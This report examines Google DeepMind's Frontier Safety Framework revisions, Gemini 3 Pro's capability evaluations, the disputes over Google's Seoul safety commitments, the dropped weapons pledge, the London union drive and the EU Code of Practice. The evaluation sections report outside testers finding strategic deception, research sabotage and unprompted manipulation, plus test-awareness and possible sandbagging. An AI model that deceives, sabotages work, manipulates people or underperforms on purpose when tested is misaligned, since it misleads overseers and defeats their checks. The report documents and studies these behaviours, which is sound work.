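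Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, with a notable gain over Deep Think in one part. Its score on a virology test did not change significantly. Experts found its longer answers generally accurate but short on novelty and detail, and said it helped mainly by saving time. Outside testers of its chemical and biological knowledge found that it might save trained users time, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them. Google kept its CBRN protections in place as a precaution.

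### Better calibration or a looser standard?

Google says the new definition is better calibrated to real-world harm. It had warned in version 2 that its levels were deliberately conservative and that nobody knew how far they would translate into actual harm. An attacker also needs restricted materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model that explains the science well may not supply. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The new wording is broader in one respect, since it also covers actors with medium resources.

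The alternative explanation is that Google loosened the standard after a model came close to it. The old definition was based on what a model enables a person to do, while the new one is based on expected harm, roughly the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. Google must therefore also estimate how many people would try and how often they would fail. Google DeepMind calls such estimates highly uncertain. Two assessors could agree about a model's abilities and still disagree about whether it had reached the level.

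Laboratory experiments offer some support for Google. Google considered, but did not publish, preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories that tested whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical biology work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of similar design. In that trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

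So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. AI made a much larger difference to work done entirely at a computer, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. These results fit Google's argument that test scores overstate the practical danger, at least for models from mid-2025.

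The November report does not show whether the new wording changed the result for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could check by applying both definitions to Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, but the report contains no such comparison and does not give the CBRN alert threshold. If Gemini 3 Pro also stays below the old threshold, the rewording made no difference to its result. If it crosses the old threshold but not the new one, Google raised the threshold and would need laboratory trials with current models to justify doing so. The experts' findings suggest that the models themselves may differ, with Deep Think giving substantial help at some stages and Gemini 3 Pro giving minimal help. However, Google did not say whether the experts and scenarios were the same for both models.

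Google is relying on its models' lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people rarely write down. In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Google had a good plan for noticing when models acquire it. The rewording also affects Google's obligations, because the framework requires neither a response plan nor a safety case below the alert threshold. The CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro are therefore voluntary.

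### Gemini 3 Pro's other results

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level. The table compares it with the two earlier models.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN alert threshold | Not reached | Reached | Not reached (new definition) |
| Cyber alert threshold | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Hard cyber challenges, older set | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
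| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The largest change was in cybersecurity. The hard challenges are designed for experienced professionals, and a model passes one if any of its many attempts succeeds. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Google made some challenges harder after testing 2.5 Pro and gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts, though Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved those two properly. Google had expected this set to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete, multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which is Google's main evidence that the model remains below the critical level.

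Julian Watchorn and Kirsten Frederiksen of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that Google had changed both the definition and the test. In *Digital fairness AI self regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework*, they argued that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the old cyber level. The 11 solved challenges do not establish that, because they test separate skills and the old level required a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. They are more convincing in their broader complaint that outsiders cannot tell a real safety improvement from a reclassification when the company controls the definitions and the tests. Google published little more than the score of zero for the new challenges.

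To test for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Some discussed an issue with a chatbot that was instructed to change their minds and could use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro both influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly. In separate simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. Google did not publish the rates. Mowshowitz praised Google for testing manipulation at all, but complained that it reported only odds ratios for the human study, which do not show how often persuasion succeeded.

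A model reaches the critical level for automating AI research when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google tested for this with five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people several hours. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three, but it remained far below the alert threshold. Outside testers found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

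The argument that Gemini 3 Pro is safe from misalignment depends largely on its low scores for stealth and situational awareness. Outside testers found that it had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour when the model works as an agent, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at hiding its actions. Mowshowitz agreed that the model posed no catastrophic risk but rejected this reasoning, because he thought a capable and badly misaligned model could do great harm without stealth.

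Low scores are also weaker evidence if a model detects that it is being tested, since it could fail on purpose. Google found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that its surroundings were artificial, and in one contradictory situation during training it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". Google looked for deliberate underperformance and found none. It could search the model's written reasoning because 99.98% of the transcripts it checked were comprehensible. Readable reasoning also matters for the framework's planned monitoring, although it may not accurately show how a model reached its answer.

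### Outside views of the framework

Overall, Mowshowitz saw no frontier safety problem with Gemini 3 Pro. He mainly criticized the report, which he thought withheld key numbers, including those on how well the protections had held up under attack. When Google released Deep Think, it explained some of its secrecy by saying that publishing details of its CBRN threat models could help people misuse AI.

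The most systematic review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers compared written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices from across the group would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably without new science.

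Two of their criticisms apply to version 3. They warned that standards could slip across the industry if companies measure their risk against their competitors'. Under version 3, Google may count weaker safeguards on a rival's equally capable model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. They also found that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Version 3 lists its predecessors only by date, and its announcement explains the new definitions in general terms, without mentioning the Deep Think alert.

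Google says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so some judgements will be subjective and the rules must change as it learns. That flexibility makes the framework harder to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

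## Disputes over Google's promises: the late safety report, the weapons pledge and the union drive

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them, and to tell the public how they assessed those risks. Ten months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and critics accused it of breaking its promises.

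### What Google promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. TIME later dated them to February 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives 21 May as the publication date. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text under the same title.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or the company's home government, which for Google is the United States. Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outside actors take part in assessing its models' risks.

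Under Paragraph VII, a company should be publicly transparent about how it carries out the first six paragraphs, but it may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government. Elsewhere, the companies promise to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do, but set no deadline.

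Google had made a similar pledge at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety evaluations (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The following dates come from TIME, Nolan and Kahn, and *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI.

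| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card |
| 2 April | Told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained, through its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, that there was no card because the release was "experimental" |
| 9 April | Had still not answered questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model |
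| 16 April | Published a short card alongside a "preview" of the model, with no mention of outside testing |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document with detailed results and a mention of unnamed "third party external testers" |
| June | Published a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, again without naming the testers |

Doshi said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a card when the finished product launches. This release was hardly limited, since Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days earlier. The 16 April preview was the same model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, relabels the April preview in a footnote as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", the name of the March release.

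Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, described the first card as "meager" and called it a sign of a race to the bottom on safety. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

People had been using the model for over a month before Google published detailed test results. The late results included important information. The model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in Google's tests, and the company was already planning more frequent testing and faster work on protections.

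### The parliamentarians' letter

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), released on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. The list of signatories later grew to 63. It included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They asked Google to:

- define deployment so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
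- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But it acknowledged that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models) had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release. Google also named three outside testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

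The British government had already been asked whether Google complied with the commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Google* (Clark, 2025), a written answer to Parliament on 7 July, the technology minister Feryal Clark did not say whether it had. She wrote that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed Google's attention to deception in its safety framework.

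Other companies also fell behind. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and by late August xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, released in July. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI had declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

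### Which commitments did Google break?

The evidence against Google is strongest on paragraph VIII, which requires it to explain the role of outsiders. Google's first card did not mention outside testing, and the company left questions about government testers unanswered from early April until late August. The exception for risk and commercial secrets does not excuse this, because it belongs to paragraph VII, and Google eventually gave the names to a magazine without apparent harm. Google could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not require an explanation for every model, but it still broke its promise by ignoring a direct question for nearly five months.

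Paragraph I is harder to apply. Google said it had run its own tests before release, and its critics have produced no evidence that it didn't. Whether government testing came in time depends on what "deploying" means, which the commitments do not define. If Google deployed the model when it opened it to the public in March, the UK institute got it too late to influence that decision. If Google deployed it only when it launched the finished version in June, the institute may have had it beforehand.

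The parliamentarians' definition makes more sense, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the company calls the release. But their case under paragraph I is incomplete. The paragraph states only that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Britain is not Google's home government. Google has also not published when Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis tested the model, so some outside testing may have come before release. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the paragraph.

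The promise to report capabilities publicly leaves the timing open, and Google did eventually report them. There is even a case for a short delay, since a launch-day deadline could push staff to rush their tests. But Google could have announced such a delay in advance, instead of giving its reasons only when reporters asked why the card was missing.

### Gemini 3 and the three demands

Google reported more promptly on later models. It disclosed Deep Think's early warning on weapons knowledge on the day it released that model. This was four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter cannot be the only reason Google reported sooner. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro with the model on 18 November, and the longer safety report later that month. It had again labelled the release a preview, but this time it did not use the label as a reason to wait.

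In its launch announcement, Google wrote that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". This largely met the demand to name testers, although the list was incomplete and Google gave no testing dates. At launch, Google did not define deployment or give a timetable for future reports. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.

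Google remains secretive about how it builds its models, a subject that the Seoul commitments barely cover. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored what developers disclose for a transparency index published in December 2025. The center's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google 5 points out of 20 for information about training data. Google earned points for explaining how websites can opt out of its data collection and why it uses AI-generated training data, but lost points for withholding its main data sources, the amount of data and the mix of languages. Google argued that details of its sources could help attackers plant harmful material in the data. That is a plausible reason for withholding a list of sources, but Google gave no reason for withholding the total amount of data.

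### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google insisted that it had kept the Seoul commitments, but it openly withdrew an older promise about weapons and surveillance. In 2018 thousands of employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by publishing AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, and technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

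Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that countries were now competing to lead in it. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

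Google was free to change its principles and did so publicly, but it gave up a rule that outsiders could check. People outside Google can often tell whether a product is a weapon, but Google itself decides how much oversight is "appropriate". Even the old rule did not clearly forbid selling general cloud services to an army, because it covered technologies made mainly to injure people. Google had also said in 2018 that it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

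### The union drive

Some of the laboratory's staff were already unhappy about military customers. Google supplied cloud services to Israel's defence ministry under a contract called Project Nimbus, and had dismissed some employees who took part in protests. In April 2025 Tech Monitor, citing the Financial Times, reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). They feared that armed forces could use their work without adequate ethical review.

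CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the union drive to the abandoned pledge on weapons and surveillance. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the organisers, puts more weight on the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. Both could be true, because dropping the pledge removed the rule that staff would most naturally have cited against such work. By spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly, staff also feared that a Google deal with the Pentagon could enable autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens.

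In May 2026 CWU members at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. The CWU and Unite, another large British union, then asked Google to recognise them voluntarily on behalf of at least 1,000 London staff. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both accounts can be true because the CWU balloted only its own members, which also makes the 98% weak evidence of support across the office.

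On 19 May Google DeepMind refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. The unions had brought an earlier case over Google UK, recorded in the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), but Google still recognised no union in Britain in May 2026.

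New legislation has made such campaigns easier to win. Since April 2026, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast in a recognition ballot, according to the UK government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Before that, at least 40% of all the workers the union would represent also had to vote in favour. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that in November Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit on its premises after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

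By 1 December 2026, a vote among about 1,200 London staff was approaching, according to Steinhorn. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and the CWU has also called for an independent ethics body. Google DeepMind argues that the unions may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

The law largely supports the company on this point, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. The unions' request was no broader. When the company rejected it, a spokesperson told the news agency AFP, in a statement carried by Alliance News, that the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. Winning the vote would therefore not give staff a say over military contracts unless Google agreed to discuss them.

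Staff have informal power because AI researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. Sofia Liguori, a researcher, resigned over the lack of human oversight in Google DeepMind's military contracts and published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind is looking to amend such clauses.

### The EU Code of Practice

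The parliamentarians and the staff could not force Google to keep a voluntary promise, but the European Union can enforce some similar duties by law. On 30 July 2025 Google said it would sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

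Developers could choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, comply.

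The "experimental" defence is also much weaker under the Act. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. Under the code, Google must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by then, with a short extension in some cases, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. It has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If Google delayed a public safety report again, European regulators might already have the details.
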